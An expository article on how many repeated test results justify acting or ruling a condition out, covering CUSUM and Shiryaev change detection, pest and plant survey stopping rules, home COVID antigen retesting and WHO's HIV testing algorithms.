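A laboratory charges the same fee for every sample, but waiting for the result mainly harms people who have the condition and need treatment. Let d be the harm that one wait does to such a person. In the main example, 69% of people with two positives have the condition and would test positive again, so a third test would delay treatment they need. The expected harm from that delay is 0.69 × d, and the test's value is 1.46. The third test is worthwhile only if d is below about 2.1, roughly a fifth of the harm of a missed case. If the clinic can follow a negative third test with a fourth, the limit rises to about 2.5.

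More generally, a doctor who would otherwise treat, and who can take only one more test, should wait for it only while the odds of the condition are below

specificity × F / [(1 − sensitivity) × M + sensitivity × d]

With tests that are otherwise free and mistakes that cost 10 each, this gives the following numbers of positives in a row:

| Base rate | Required if a wait costs 0.5 | Required if a wait costs 3 |
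|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 3 |

In Habbema's blood-clot example, treatment saves 8 in 100 patients with a clot and kills 1 in 100 without one. Suppose the chance of a clot is 30% and a test as accurate as the one in the main example is available. For every 100 such patients, testing prevents 0.67 deaths from needless treatment and causes 0.24 by missing clots, so it saves about 0.43 lives before counting the delay. If waiting for the result kills 1 in every 100 patients with a clot whose treatment it delays, the delay causes 0.27 deaths and the test is worthwhile. If waiting kills 3 in 100, the delay causes 0.81 deaths and the doctor should treat at once.

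The doctor may also be able to start treatment while waiting for the result and stop if the test is negative. This avoids most of the delay and exposes healthy patients to only part of the treatment's risk, but it doesn't work for irreversible actions such as surgery. Waiting can harm healthy people too, for instance if they must stay in quarantine until the result arrives, and that harm also counts against doing another test.

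### Conditions that begin during monitoring

When a hospital monitors a ward or an engineer monitors a machine, the problem they are looking for is absent at first and begins at an unknown time. No test result can rule it out for good, because it may start the next day. The useful measures are how long monitoring runs before a false alarm and how soon it detects the problem once it begins.

The simplest rule is to act after n alarms in a row. Let q be the chance that one check gives an alarm, and Eₙ the average number of checks until n consecutive alarms. Getting n in a row means first getting n − 1, which takes Eₙ₋₁ checks on average, and then making one more check. With probability q that check completes the run, and otherwise the count starts again. So

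Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − q) × Eₙ

Eₙ = (Eₙ₋₁ + 1) / q

with E₀ = 0. Before the condition begins, q is the false-positive rate of 5%. Afterwards, it is the sensitivity of 90%.

| Alarms in a row | Checks until a false alarm | Checks until detection | Chance that the first action is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.1 | 98% |
| 2 | 420 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 3 | about 8,400 | 3.7 | 11% |

The last column assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance that the condition begins at any given check. With hourly checks, requiring three alarms instead of one lengthens the average time to a false alarm from 20 hours to almost a year, and delays detection by less than three hours.

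The intervals are this long only if errors are independent. Suppose that 5% of checks still give a false alarm, but half of all false alarms recur at the next check, as might happen with a drifting sensor. Two false alarms in a row would then occur after about 78 checks instead of 420, and three in a row after about 158 instead of 8,400. Checking less often may help if the cause of the error soon passes.

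### Page's cumulative sum

Counting consecutive alarms has a weakness, which is that one negative erases everything before it. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which subtracts evidence instead. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) gives the version for yes-or-no results:

new total = max(0, old total + W)

Here W is the logarithm of the result's likelihood ratio, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold. The method resembles Wald's test without the lower boundary. The monitor resets negative totals to zero because months of good results would otherwise build up a large negative total, which the bad results from a new fault would have to cancel before the monitor could raise an alarm.

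With the test that is right 70% of the time, every positive adds one step and every negative subtracts one. The same kind of calculation as for runs gives:

| Rule | Checks until a false alarm | Checks until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Five alarms in a row | 586 | 16.5 |
| CUSUM reaching 6 steps | 687 | 13.1 |
| Six alarms in a row | 1,958 | 25.0 |
| CUSUM reaching 8 steps | 3,820 | 18.1 |

The cumulative sum gives fewer false alarms and faster detection in both comparisons. For the stronger test in the main example, the choice hardly matters. A positive adds 2.89 and a negative subtracts 2.25, so reaching an alarm height of 8.6 takes three positives in a row, or a slightly longer series such as two positives, a negative and two more positives. The cumulative sum detects the condition after 3.6 checks instead of 3.7, but gives a false alarm about every 8,000 checks instead of 8,400.

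According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), the first major use of the yes-or-no version of CUSUM was in surgery, where Steiner and colleagues tracked whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had moved away from an acceptable level. Each operation involves a new patient with a different risk, so the weight given to each outcome can be adjusted for how ill the patient was.

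Some statisticians have tried to improve the cumulative sum by adding rules about consecutive signals, such as two out of two or two out of three. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) repeated one comparison of these methods with 100 million simulated series per case, after correcting the alarm limits. A plain cumulative sum with a slightly adjusted setting performed better than every combined version, and the paper found no convincing reason to abandon even the standard setting.

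### Shiryaev's rule

Neither method uses the rate at which the condition arises. Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, showed how to use it. In the simplest version, which Bather (1967), in *On a Quickest Detection Problem*, describes, the condition has the same chance r of starting at each check if it has not started already. The monitor keeps track of the odds that it has started:

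new odds = (old odds + r) / (1 − r) × likelihood ratio of the result

The first part allows for the chance that the condition has just begun, and the second is the usual update. The monitor raises an alarm when the corresponding probability crosses a fixed threshold. With the test in the main example, after a long run of negatives, the probabilities are:

| Chance of starting at each check | 1 positive | 2 in a row | 3 in a row | 4 in a row |
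|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 98% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 80% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | 28% | 87% | 99.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 3.7% | 41% | 93% |

If the alarm threshold is 50%, each tenfold fall in the rate adds one to the number of positives required. The right threshold depends on how harmful a delay is compared with a false alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives Shiryaev's measure of loss as the probability of a false alarm plus a constant times the average delay after the condition begins. A more urgent condition calls for a larger constant, which lowers the threshold. Finding the exact threshold usually takes a computer. If the chance of the condition starting stays the same over time and the test results are independent, no other rule has a lower expected loss than using this threshold.

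Many monitors have no reliable estimate of r. For these, *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) recommends the cumulative sum, which doesn't need one. When false alarms must be very rare, its worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible for a given average time between false alarms. Knowing r also matters less when the condition is rare. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reports that the cumulative sum is close to optimal even by Shiryaev's measure when false alarms must be very rare and the chance of the condition starting at each check is small enough.

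## How many clear results show that a condition is absent

Monitoring rules help people recognise that a condition has begun. After an eradication campaign or contact with an infected person, the problem is the reverse, because people want to know how many negative results in a row show that nothing is there. The odds form of Bayes' theorem covers this too:

odds after n negatives = odds before × [(1 − sensitivity) / specificity]ⁿ

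Suppose the tester will tolerate a remaining probability r that the condition is present. The odds must then fall to r/(1 − r) or lower. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n = ln[odds before × (1 − r) / r] / ln[specificity / (1 − sensitivity)], rounded up

If the answer is zero or less, the probability is already low enough. If the only options are acting and clearing the case, r is the action threshold, so (1 − r)/r equals M/F, the harm from a missed case divided by the harm from a false alarm.

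If a survey finds a pest 70% of the time when the pest is present and never gives a false positive, a single sighting proves that the pest is there. Each clear survey multiplies the odds that it is present by 0.3. The table shows the probability that the pest is present after repeated clear surveys, for three starting probabilities.

| Clear surveys | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
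|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 23.1% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 0.99% | 8.3% | 44.8% |
| 3 | 0.30% | 2.6% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 0.09% | 0.80% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.24% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.65% |

It takes two, four or six clear surveys to bring the probability that the condition is present below 1%. When the base rate is high, confirming a condition takes fewer positives, but ruling it out takes more negatives because the odds start higher.

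Sensitivity now matters more than specificity because it determines the small denominator of the ratio specificity / (1 − sensitivity). For the test in the main example, this ratio is 9.5. Perfect specificity would raise it only to 10, while a sensitivity of 99% would raise it to 95. Losing 10 points of sensitivity lowers the ratio slightly more than losing 45 points of specificity. Specificity still matters because a false positive interrupts a run of clear results and cancels the evidence from about 1.3 of them.

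*Invasive species eradication* (Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the effect of the starting probability with two islands where managers have poisoned rats. The bait covered all of one island but left large gaps on the other. If equally thorough surveys then find no rats on either, managers should be more confident that the first island is free of rats. Managers who are already 90% sure of success need surveys with a combined 53% chance of finding survivors, if any remain, to become 95% sure, or a 91% chance to become 99% sure. Two independent surveys that each have a 70% chance of finding survivors provide that 91%, which matches the first column of the table.

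The sensitivity used must be the chance of detecting the last few survivors, which are harder to find than a thriving population. Suppose a survey has a 21% chance of finding any one animal. It will find at least one of five animals about 69% of the time, but a lone survivor only 21% of the time. If the probability that animals remain starts at 50%, reducing it below 1% takes four clear surveys when the possible survivors number five, but 20 when there may be only one. Ramsey and colleagues therefore generally calculate the chance of detection by assuming that the pest occupies only one cell of a map grid.

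A chance of the condition being present that is low enough for one zone may also be too high across many. If a manager declares 10 separate zones clear with 95% certainty in each, the chance that all 10 are clear is only about 60%. To be 95% sure that the whole area is clear, the manager needs about 99.5% certainty in each zone. If each zone starts with a 50% chance of having the condition, that requires five clear surveys per zone instead of three.

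### The rule of three

A well-known rule about clear results concerns a different quantity. The rule of three applies when an event has not occurred in n independent trials, and puts the event's rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the rate is q, the chance of n trials without the event is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, which is almost exactly 3/n. (The "Rule of Three" for estimating accuracy without a reference test is unrelated.)

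If a factory inspects 300 different parts with a test that misses no faults, and finds none, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its parts are faulty. This calculation, known as the rule of three, puts an upper limit on a rate across many cases. It uses no base rate, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular island still has rats after several clear surveys.

Field biologists use a similar calculation to plan repeated surveys of one place. Wyngaarden and DeMarche (2026), in *Imperfect detection biases occupancy estimates in plants*, use the formula given earlier for repeated bowel-cancer tests to calculate how many surveys give a 95% chance of finding a plant at least once where it is present. One survey detected snorkelwort, a rare plant that grows in rain-filled pools on granite outcrops in the southeastern United States, in an occupied pool 87% of the time on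 average, so two surveys are enough. They also reviewed 16 publications covering 1,427 kinds of plants, for which the average was 46%, so five surveys are needed.

Surveyors can use this formula to limit how often they overlook an occupied site, but it doesn't give the probability that a site with no sightings is empty. That also depends on how likely the plant was to be there before the surveys. After five clear surveys, each with a 46% chance of detecting the plant if it is present, the probability that it is there is 0.5% if it was 10% beforehand, 4.4% if it was 50%, and 29% if it was 90%. The formula is suitable for planning a census in which few occupied sites should go unnoticed, but someone about to build on a particular site needs to know the probability that the plant is there.

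### When to stop looking for a weed

Targets such as a 95% chance of detection or a 1% remaining risk leave out the cost of surveys. In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) calculated how many years of clear surveys minimise the net expected cost of ending a weed eradication programme. Each further survey costs money, but stopping too soon lets a surviving weed escape and cause damage. Their model uses the weed's detectability and its persistence, the chance that it survives from one year to the next. They found the exact optimum by dynamic programming, which works backward from later decisions, and a simple rule of thumb came close to it.

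A simplified model without persistence shows how the costs determine the number of surveys. Let p be the current probability that the weed is present, s the sensitivity of a survey, c its price, and E the cost of wrongly declaring eradication instead of finding the weed now. Because the survey gives no false alarms, the testing threshold is simply c / (s × E), and another survey is worthwhile while p is above it. Each clear survey lowers p, so this is a monotone case and looking one survey ahead is enough. With the 70% survey, the best number of clear surveys before stopping is:

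| Cost of a wrong declaration | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 surveys | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 surveys | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1,000 surveys | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 10,000 surveys | 6 | 8 | 10 |

A tenfold error in the estimated damage changes the required number of surveys by only about two, but even a rough estimate can be hard to get when the damage includes the loss of native species. A fixed 1% limit still implies a value for the damage from a wrong declaration, which with this survey is about 143 times the cost of one survey.

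Regan and colleagues report that managers commonly declare eradication ad hoc, after the time that seeds are thought to survive, or at an arbitrary 1% or 5% chance that the weed remains. Ramsey and colleagues report that a popular rule for animals is two years without a detection, while the usual period for weeds is three to five years. These rules don't account for how likely a survey is to detect the species. If a weed has a 50% chance of being present before the surveys, three clear annual surveys reduce that chance to 2.6% if each has a sensitivity of 70%, but only to 13.6% if each has the 46% average from the plant review.

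Regan and colleagues applied their model to bitterweed, a North American plant that had invaded Australia, and concluded that the programme there had been cautious about when to stop. Their model gave a recommended wait of three years of clear surveys, at the short end of the usual range for weeds. Rout and McCarthy (2008), in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, used the same data and got 11 years. They calculated the probability that the weed was still present from the record of past sightings, instead of from detectability and persistence, which are often hard to estimate. The resulting probabilities were much higher, so the recommended wait was longer.

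With a gap this large, the choice of model matters at least as much as the costs. *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species* criticises both approaches for not allowing for uncertainty. Uncertainty about a survey's sensitivity tends to lengthen the search, because a run of clear surveys is also evidence that the sensitivity is low. Suppose the sensitivity is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. The average is still 70%, but reducing the probability that the species is present from 50% to below 1% takes six clear surveys, instead of the four needed when the sensitivity is known to be 70%.

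### Repeating a negative coronavirus test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued a rule on how many times to repeat a negative home coronavirus test. These antigen tests detect proteins from the virus and miss more infections than laboratory PCR tests, which detect its genetic material. In *At-Home COVID-19 Antigen Tests* (2022), the FDA advised people with symptoms to repeat a negative test after 48 hours, for at least two tests in total. It advised people without symptoms who believed they had been exposed to take at least three tests, 48 hours apart. A positive result at any point means the person most likely has COVID-19. In November 2022 the agency revised the authorisations of all these tests to include repeat testing.

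The advice rests on a study that the FDA helped to design. Soni, Herbert and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of Rapid Antigen Tests to Detect Symptomatic and Asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, enrolled 7,361 people in the United States between October 2021 and January 2022. Every 48 hours for about two weeks, participants took an antigen test at home and posted a swab to a laboratory for PCR. The analysis covered the 5,353 who had no symptoms and tested negative on the first day. Of these, 154 later tested positive by PCR, 57 with symptoms that day and 97 without.

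Soni and colleagues counted an infection as detected if at least one antigen test was positive. They calculated sensitivity for people who started testing on the day of their first positive PCR, and overall sensitivity for those who started at any time in the first week.

| Group | One test | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, starting in the first week | 82.5% | 93.4% | 94.3% |
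| No symptoms, starting in the first week | 34.4% | 55.3% | 68.5% |
| Symptoms, starting on the first day | 59.6% | 92.2% | 93.6% |
| No symptoms, starting on the first day | 9.3% | 39.3% | 56.4% |

In the first-week figures, a third test added less than one percentage point for people with symptoms, which supports stopping at two, but 13 points for people without symptoms. Three negatives without symptoms still leave more doubt than two with symptoms. If the chance of infection is 20% beforehand, two negatives reduce it to about 1.6% for someone with symptoms, while three reduce it only to about 7% for someone without. The FDA suggests that people who are still concerned after their last negative take a PCR test, take another antigen test or call a health care provider.

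The 48-hour gap matters because the amount of virus usually grows in the first days. On the day of the first positive PCR, more than three quarters of the people without symptoms had little virus in their samples. Six days later, most had much more. Three tests found 56% of these infections. They would have found about 25% if each test had kept its first-day sensitivity of 9.3% and errors had been independent. Some of these people also developed symptoms after the first day, and the test works better once people have symptoms. Three tests taken within an hour would probably have found less than 25%, since a person with too little virus for the first test would have too little for the others. Soni and colleagues have no data on intervals shorter than 48 hours, so they can't say whether a one-day gap would be enough.

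Waiting can help with pests for the same reason. *Field quantifications of probability of detection and search patterns to form protocols* proposes declaring yellow crazy ants eradicated after one clear assessment by detector dogs, if the dogs have about an 80% chance of finding the ants and search at least a year after treatment. The delay presumably gives surviving colonies time to grow. At that detection rate, one clear assessment lowers a 10% chance that ants remain to 2.2%, but a 50% chance only to 17%, so the proposal makes sense only where treatment usually works. The dogs may do better than 80% because they pass a nest on several search lines. The paper puts their cumulative chance of detection at over 95%, though the passes may not be fully independent.

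Separate visits also help if detectability varies at random, for instance with the weather. Moore, McCarthy and colleagues (2014), in *The Optimal Number of Surveys when Detectability Varies*, model the choice between more surveys and longer ones when each visit has a fixed cost, such as travel. Suppose a search finds a species 90% of the time on good days and 50% on bad days, and good and bad days are equally common. Two visits on unrelated days find it 91% of the time. Searching twice on the same day finds it 87% of the time, because both searches may fall on a bad day. Whether the extra four percentage points justify a second journey depends on the cost of travel.

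The FDA's advice is harder to defend for people with no symptoms and no known exposure. *Understanding At-Home OTC COVID-19 Antigen Diagnostic Test Results*, a page for users, recommends that they take three tests over five days, while telling them that they are unlikely to be infected. If 0.5% of them are infected, each person's chance of infection is already below a 1% limit before any test. Testing them can still make sense for finding infections across a population, but it produces false positives. In the study, about 0.4% of antigen tests were positive among people who never had a positive PCR. At that rate, three tests would give a false positive to up to 1.2% of uninfected people, and only about 22% of people with a positive result would be infected.

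Soni and colleagues nevertheless advise treating any positive as an infection without retesting. That is reasonable for people with a 20% chance of infection, because about 93% of their positives would be correct, but not for a group where infection is this rare.

### Conditions that the test cannot detect

All these calculations assume that every test has some chance of finding the condition. If the test can't detect a share u of the cases that are present, and finds each of the others with probability s, then with no false alarms

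odds after n negatives = odds before × [u + (1 − u) × (1 − s)ⁿ]

The term in brackets never falls below u, so repeated clear results can lower the odds only so far, just as persistent false positives limit how far repeated positives can raise them. If a survey finds 70% of infestations overall but can never find 5% of them, four clear surveys reduce a 50% chance that the pest is present to 5.2%. The chance would fall to 0.8% if each survey had an independent 70% chance of finding any infestation. Ten clear surveys leave a 4.8% chance, and further surveys can't bring it below that.

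The higher the starting probability, the smaller the undetectable share, u, must be for clear results to bring the probability of the condition below 1%. It must be less than about 9% when the starting probability is 10%, 1% when it is 50%, and 0.1% when it is 90%. Clear results from the same test can't show how large u is, because the test can't distinguish undetectable cases from true absences.

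In the coronavirus study, only PCR detected such cases. Twenty of the 154 infected people had a single positive PCR with negative ones before and after it, and none of the 20 ever had a positive antigen test. Leaving them out raises the first-week sensitivity of three antigen tests in people without symptoms from 68.5% to 79.0%. Soni and colleagues do not know what these brief positives mean for patients. All 20 people had very little virus in their samples, so these infections may matter little to someone who wants to know whether a person is likely to infect others. For someone who wants to rule out any infection, the relevant figure is 68.5%.

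A plant can be present only as dormant seeds, which leaves nothing for a surveyor to see. Wyngaarden and DeMarche found that annual plants with seed banks were harder to detect on average than plants without hidden stages, though hidden stages of all kinds explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in detectability. Their estimate for snorkelwort comes from repeated surveys within a season that sometimes found the plant and sometimes missed it. A pool that contained only seeds all season would look empty in every survey, so their figure of two surveys can't rule out seeds.

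More surveys in the same season would not help, but surveys in later years might. Suppose the seeds left at a site have a 30% chance of producing a visible plant in any one year, and a survey finds such a plant 90% of the time. If the chance that the weed is present starts at 50%, ten clear surveys in one year lower it to 41%, while one clear survey a year for ten years lowers it to 4.1%.

Some animals avoid traps however long the traps stay out. Ramsey and colleagues recommend combining detection methods, including cameras and searches for traces of DNA, which don't require the animal to approach a device. If traps can never catch 5% of survivors, an eleventh clear trap survey would leave the chance that survivors remain at 4.8%, the same as after ten. One clear camera survey would reduce it to about 1.5% if the camera survey has a 70% chance of recording any survivor.

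## Which base rate to use, and how the HIV testing rule changed with it

Every calculation of how many positive or negative results to require starts from the base rate among the people tested, because they produce all the true and false positives. Published figures usually give the prevalence in a whole population, but the people who take a test are rarely a random sample of it. People who come in because of symptoms or a known exposure are more likely than average to have the condition, while people who already know they have it mostly don't get tested.

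The two figures can diverge widely over time, as they did for HIV in Africa. WHO (2019), a policy brief from the World Health Organization, puts adult prevalence in eastern and southern Africa at 7.1% in 2010 and 7.0% in 2018. Prevalence held steady partly because treatment lets people with HIV live longer. Over the same years, the share of adults with undiagnosed HIV fell from 2.8% to 1.0%. A country that based its testing rule on prevalence would have seen no reason to change it, even though a growing share of its positive diagnoses were false.

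### The 5% rule

WHO's standard is a predictive value of at least 99%. Clinics reach it by giving different tests in turn, each with a sensitivity of at least 99% and a specificity of at least 98%. Fonner, Sands and colleagues (2020) report in *Country adherence to WHO recommendations to improve the quality of HIV diagnosis* that WHO has recommended two versions of this procedure since 1997. A diagnosis required two positives in a row where at least 5% of the people tested had HIV, and three where fewer did.

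The counting formula comes close to the same cut-off. At the minimum accuracy, each positive has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.02 = 49.5, which gives these results for a 99% target:

| Independent positives in a row | Combined likelihood ratio | Lowest base rate that reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 2,450 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 121,287 | 0.08% |

At a base rate of 5%, two positive results give a 99.2% chance that the person has HIV. The official cut-off is therefore slightly cautious, since between 3.9% and 5% it requires a third test when two are enough under the formula. The margin is narrower in practice, because repeating tests after conflicting results creates another opportunity for error. With the error rates in WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2024), which allow for this, two tests reach 99% at a base rate of about 4.6%.

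Fonner and colleagues say the rule depends on prevalence among the people being tested, but WHO told countries to choose between the two versions using published prevalence estimates. Using published estimates made little difference in 1997, when few people with HIV in Africa were on treatment.

### Treatment-adjusted prevalence

Most people on treatment have no reason to take another test. Tippett Barr, Lowrance and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes*, therefore remove them from both parts of the fraction:

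treatment-adjusted prevalence = (adults with HIV − adults on treatment) / (all adults − adults on treatment)

In Malawi in 2019, about 1,000,000 of 11,236,000 adults had HIV and 785,000 were on treatment. That leaves 215,000 out of 10,451,000, or 2.1%.

| 2019 | Adults with HIV who are on treatment | Adult prevalence | Treatment-adjusted prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 79.8% | 12.8% | 2.9% |
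| Western Kenya | 74.9% | 12.7% | 3.5% |
| Malawi | 78.5% | 8.9% | 2.1% |
| South Sudan | 18.2% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

By adult prevalence, the first three countries are well above the 5% cut-off and South Sudan is below it. By the adjusted figure, all four are below it, and Malawi and South Sudan are equal.

The adjusted figure estimates prevalence in a population, and prevalence among people who come to a clinic may be higher or lower. When health workers in Zimbabwe offered tests to patients in 2018, 5.1% were positive, well above the adjusted figure of 2.9%, presumably because sick people are more likely to have HIV. In western Kenya only 0.8% were positive, although the adjusted prevalence was 3.5%. Tippett Barr and colleagues found that clinics there were not offering tests routinely at every point of care. After two independent positives, the probability of having HIV would be 99.2% at the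 Zimbabwean rate and 95.2% at the Kenyan rate.

A programme's own positivity, the share of people tested whom it diagnoses as positive, has a different flaw. Some people who already know they have HIV test again, often before starting treatment. In Malawi, WHO estimates, they account for almost half of the positives that clinics record as new. The brief projects that 8.4% of Malawian adults would have HIV in 2025, that 1.5% of tests would be positive, and that only 0.5% would be positive for someone who did not already know. The formula gives very different answers for the three figures:

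| Base rate used for Malawi in 2025 | Probability after two positives | Wrong diagnoses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4% (adult prevalence) | 99.6% | 4 |
| 1.5% (all positives) | 97.4% | 26 |
| 0.5% (new positives only) | 92.5% | 75 |

WHO's own projection uses the middle row and comes out slightly lower, at under 97% with two tests and above 99.9% with three. The bottom row applies to someone who has never had a positive diagnosis. People who retest after an earlier diagnosis do have HIV, so including them raises the average predictive value without making anyone else's result more reliable. Even at a base rate of 0.5%, three positives give a predictive value of 99.8%.

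In the 2019 brief, WHO encouraged countries to move to three tests as their positivity and treatment-adjusted prevalence fell below 5%, and allowed those above 5% to keep using two for the time being. It advised against using two tests for some groups and three for others in the same country. The 2024 guide describes the 2019 recommendation more simply, as three tests for every country regardless of prevalence.

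### Why the third test costs so little

Almost everyone who comes for an HIV test takes only the first one. For Malawi in 2019, WHO estimated more than 4 million first tests, 270,000 second tests and, under the new rule, 120,000 third tests. Requiring a third positive would add less than 2% to the cost of the testing programme, and this would fall to about 0.6% by 2025 as fewer people needed a third test.

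The 2024 guide gives modelled results for every 100,000 people tested. The last two columns below follow from its figures.

| People tested who have HIV | Wrong diagnoses, two tests | Wrong diagnoses, three tests | Added cost of third test | Cost per wrong diagnosis avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.1 | 0.86 | $23,893 | $566 |
| 5% | 45.4 | 0.91 | $11,526 | $259 |
| 1% | 47.4 | 0.95 | $1,632 | $35 |
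| 0.5% | 47.6 | 0.95 | $396 | $8 |

With two tests, the number of wrong diagnoses hardly depends on the base rate, because nearly everyone tested is uninfected in every row. The predictive value falls from 99.6% to 91.2% only because there are fewer correct diagnoses. A country whose base rate drops below 5% therefore misdiagnoses about as many people as before, though it could now prevent those errors much more cheaply.

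The table also suggests that the old cut-off was never a good guide to costs. Eaton, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing HIV testing services in sub-Saharan Africa*, put the lifetime cost of treating one person at $3,000. At that cost, the third test would save money even when 10% of the people tested have HIV, before counting the distress of a false diagnosis. However, it would delay some correct diagnoses. If each test detects 99% of infections, 98% of people with HIV get two positives in a row and 97% get three, so about one infected person in 100 would have to come back for more tests.

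For hepatitis B and C, WHO used similar arithmetic and chose fewer tests. In *One or two serological assay testing strategy*, Parry, Easterbrook and Sands (2017) calculated that with a specificity of 99% and a prevalence of 1%, half of all positive results from a single test would be false. WHO still recommended a single antibody or antigen test in most settings. Patients need a further test for the virus itself before they start treatment, so a false positive leads to another test instead of lifelong medication. Parry and colleagues also doubted that clinics could keep a second test in stock when they would use it fewer than 300 times for every 10,000 people. The low price of a third HIV test does not remove this difficulty.

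### When the tests disagree

The HIV rule must also cover a positive result followed by a negative one. The table lists the instructions in WHO's 2019 brief alongside the probability of infection, calculated as if all errors were independent.

| Results in order | Probability at 1% | Probability at 5% | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test negative | 0.01% | 0.05% | Report negative |
| All three positive | 99.9% | over 99.9% | Report positive |
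| First and second positive, third negative | 20% | 57% | Inconclusive, return in 14 days |
| First positive, second negative, first negative when repeated | 0.005% | 0.03% | Report negative |
| First positive, second negative, first positive when repeated | up to 20% | up to 57% | Inconclusive, return in 14 days |

The last row gives upper limits because the clinic repeats the same product, whose errors may recur. If the repeat added no information, the probabilities would be 0.5% and 2.6%.

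A probability of 20% or 57% is too low to start lifelong treatment and too high to tell someone they are uninfected, so a third verdict makes sense. Fajardo, Lastrucci and colleagues (2023) explain in *Country adoption of WHO 2019 guidance on HIV testing strategies and algorithms* that the 14-day wait helps show whether the person was infected recently. A new infection should produce more antibodies in that time. The person then repeats the full procedure, starting with the first test.

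Some countries instead use the third test as a tie-breaker. They diagnose HIV if the first test is positive, the second negative and the third positive. These are the same results as in the third row, two positives and a negative, so at a base rate of 1% about four in five of these diagnoses would be wrong. WHO advises against the practice. Its 2024 guide cites a review in which 16 of the 30 studies that reported false positive diagnoses involved a tie-breaker. In one of the studies, 123 of 129 false positives came from the tie-breaker.

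WHO recommends that a different health worker repeat the whole testing procedure before the patient starts treatment, mainly to catch swapped samples and mislabelled results.

### Results in the field

All these figures assume that the tests err independently. Patel, Ikpe and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of HIV rapid testing algorithm in Nigeria*, report household survey results for 204,930 people, of whom 1.4% had HIV. Nigeria's national rule required two positives and allowed a tie-breaker. Of the 2,958 people it diagnosed, more specialised tests confirmed 2,800, a predictive value of 94.7% (the paper gives 94.5%). The formula gives a higher value, 97.1%, for two independent positives at that base rate.

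The tie-breaker explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. It produced 72 of the diagnoses, and the paper doesn't report how many of those were wrong. The other 2,886 diagnoses rested on two positive tests in a row. Their predictive value was 97.0% if all 72 tie-breaker diagnoses were wrong and 94.5% if none were, both below 99%.

The survey also shows roughly how often the second test repeated the first test's error. The first test was falsely positive for 2,303 people. If errors were independent and the second test had a specificity of 98%, it would have been wrong for about 46 of them, or 2%. It was wrong for between 86 and 158, or 3.7% to 6.9%. Patel and colleagues suspect tester error, since the survey trained more than 500 people, some of whom had never used a rapid test. The number of errors may be somewhat lower, because 131 of the 158 unconfirmed diagnoses ended with an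 indeterminate result, and some of those people may have been infected.

To reach 99%, a third test would have had to clear at least 83% of the 158. A test with independent errors would clear 98%, so the third test could have repeated many more of the earlier errors than that and still reached 99%.

A model by Eaton and colleagues is much more pessimistic, giving a predictive value of only 90.7% for three positives at a prevalence of 1%, where the formula gives 99.9%. They assume that a false positive has a 20% chance of causing another on the next test, for instance because heat or a careless tester affects both, and that otherwise the next test errs at its usual 2%. The false-positive rate for three tests is then

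0.02 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02)² = 0.093%

which is about 117 times the 0.0008% for independent errors. They also assume an overall sensitivity of 90%, but raising it to 97% would lift the predictive value only to 91.3%, so the recurring errors account for nearly all of the gap. If they are right about the 20%, three tests reach WHO's standard only when about 9% or more of the people tested have HIV.

The 20% is an assumption, and the Nigerian data suggest a weaker link, at least between the first two tests. Eaton and colleagues also use records from Malawi, which fit independence well. About 4% of people tested there in 2017 were positive, and at that rate the formula predicts that 1.0% of two-test diagnoses are wrong. When clinics retested 174,078 people before treatment, 1,481 (0.9%) tested negative. But a retest with the same products would miss any false positive that recurs, so Malawi's true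 error rate could be higher. The Nigerian survey used different tests to confirm its results.

The 2024 guide cites the same model for a predictive value of 99.8% with three tests at 1% prevalence. In the paper, that figure is for people who had already tested positive on a self-test or community test before they came to the clinic, so they had four positive results. For everyone else, the model gives 90.7%.

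Patel and colleagues point out that a country could keep two tests and rely on the retest before treatment. More than 90% of the people who reach the retest have HIV, so two further positives should bring the predictive value above 99%. This works if the original mistakes came from testers or mixed-up samples, but less well if a person's blood reacts to both products. WHO says the retest does not replace the third test.

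### How countries responded

National policies have been slow to follow the rule. Fonner and colleagues reviewed 91 of them up to April 2018 and found that 24 adhered to WHO's recommendations. Among the 47 low-prevalence countries that did not, 35 diagnosed HIV after only two positives. Fajardo and colleagues found that 21 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region required three positives by December 2021. Zimbabwe was the only one of the 11 countries with a prevalence of 5% or more to do so. The old rule had allowed two tests in those 11 countries, and wide treatment coverage there can make the base rate among people tested differ most from prevalence. Both reviews cover written policies, so practice in clinics may differ.

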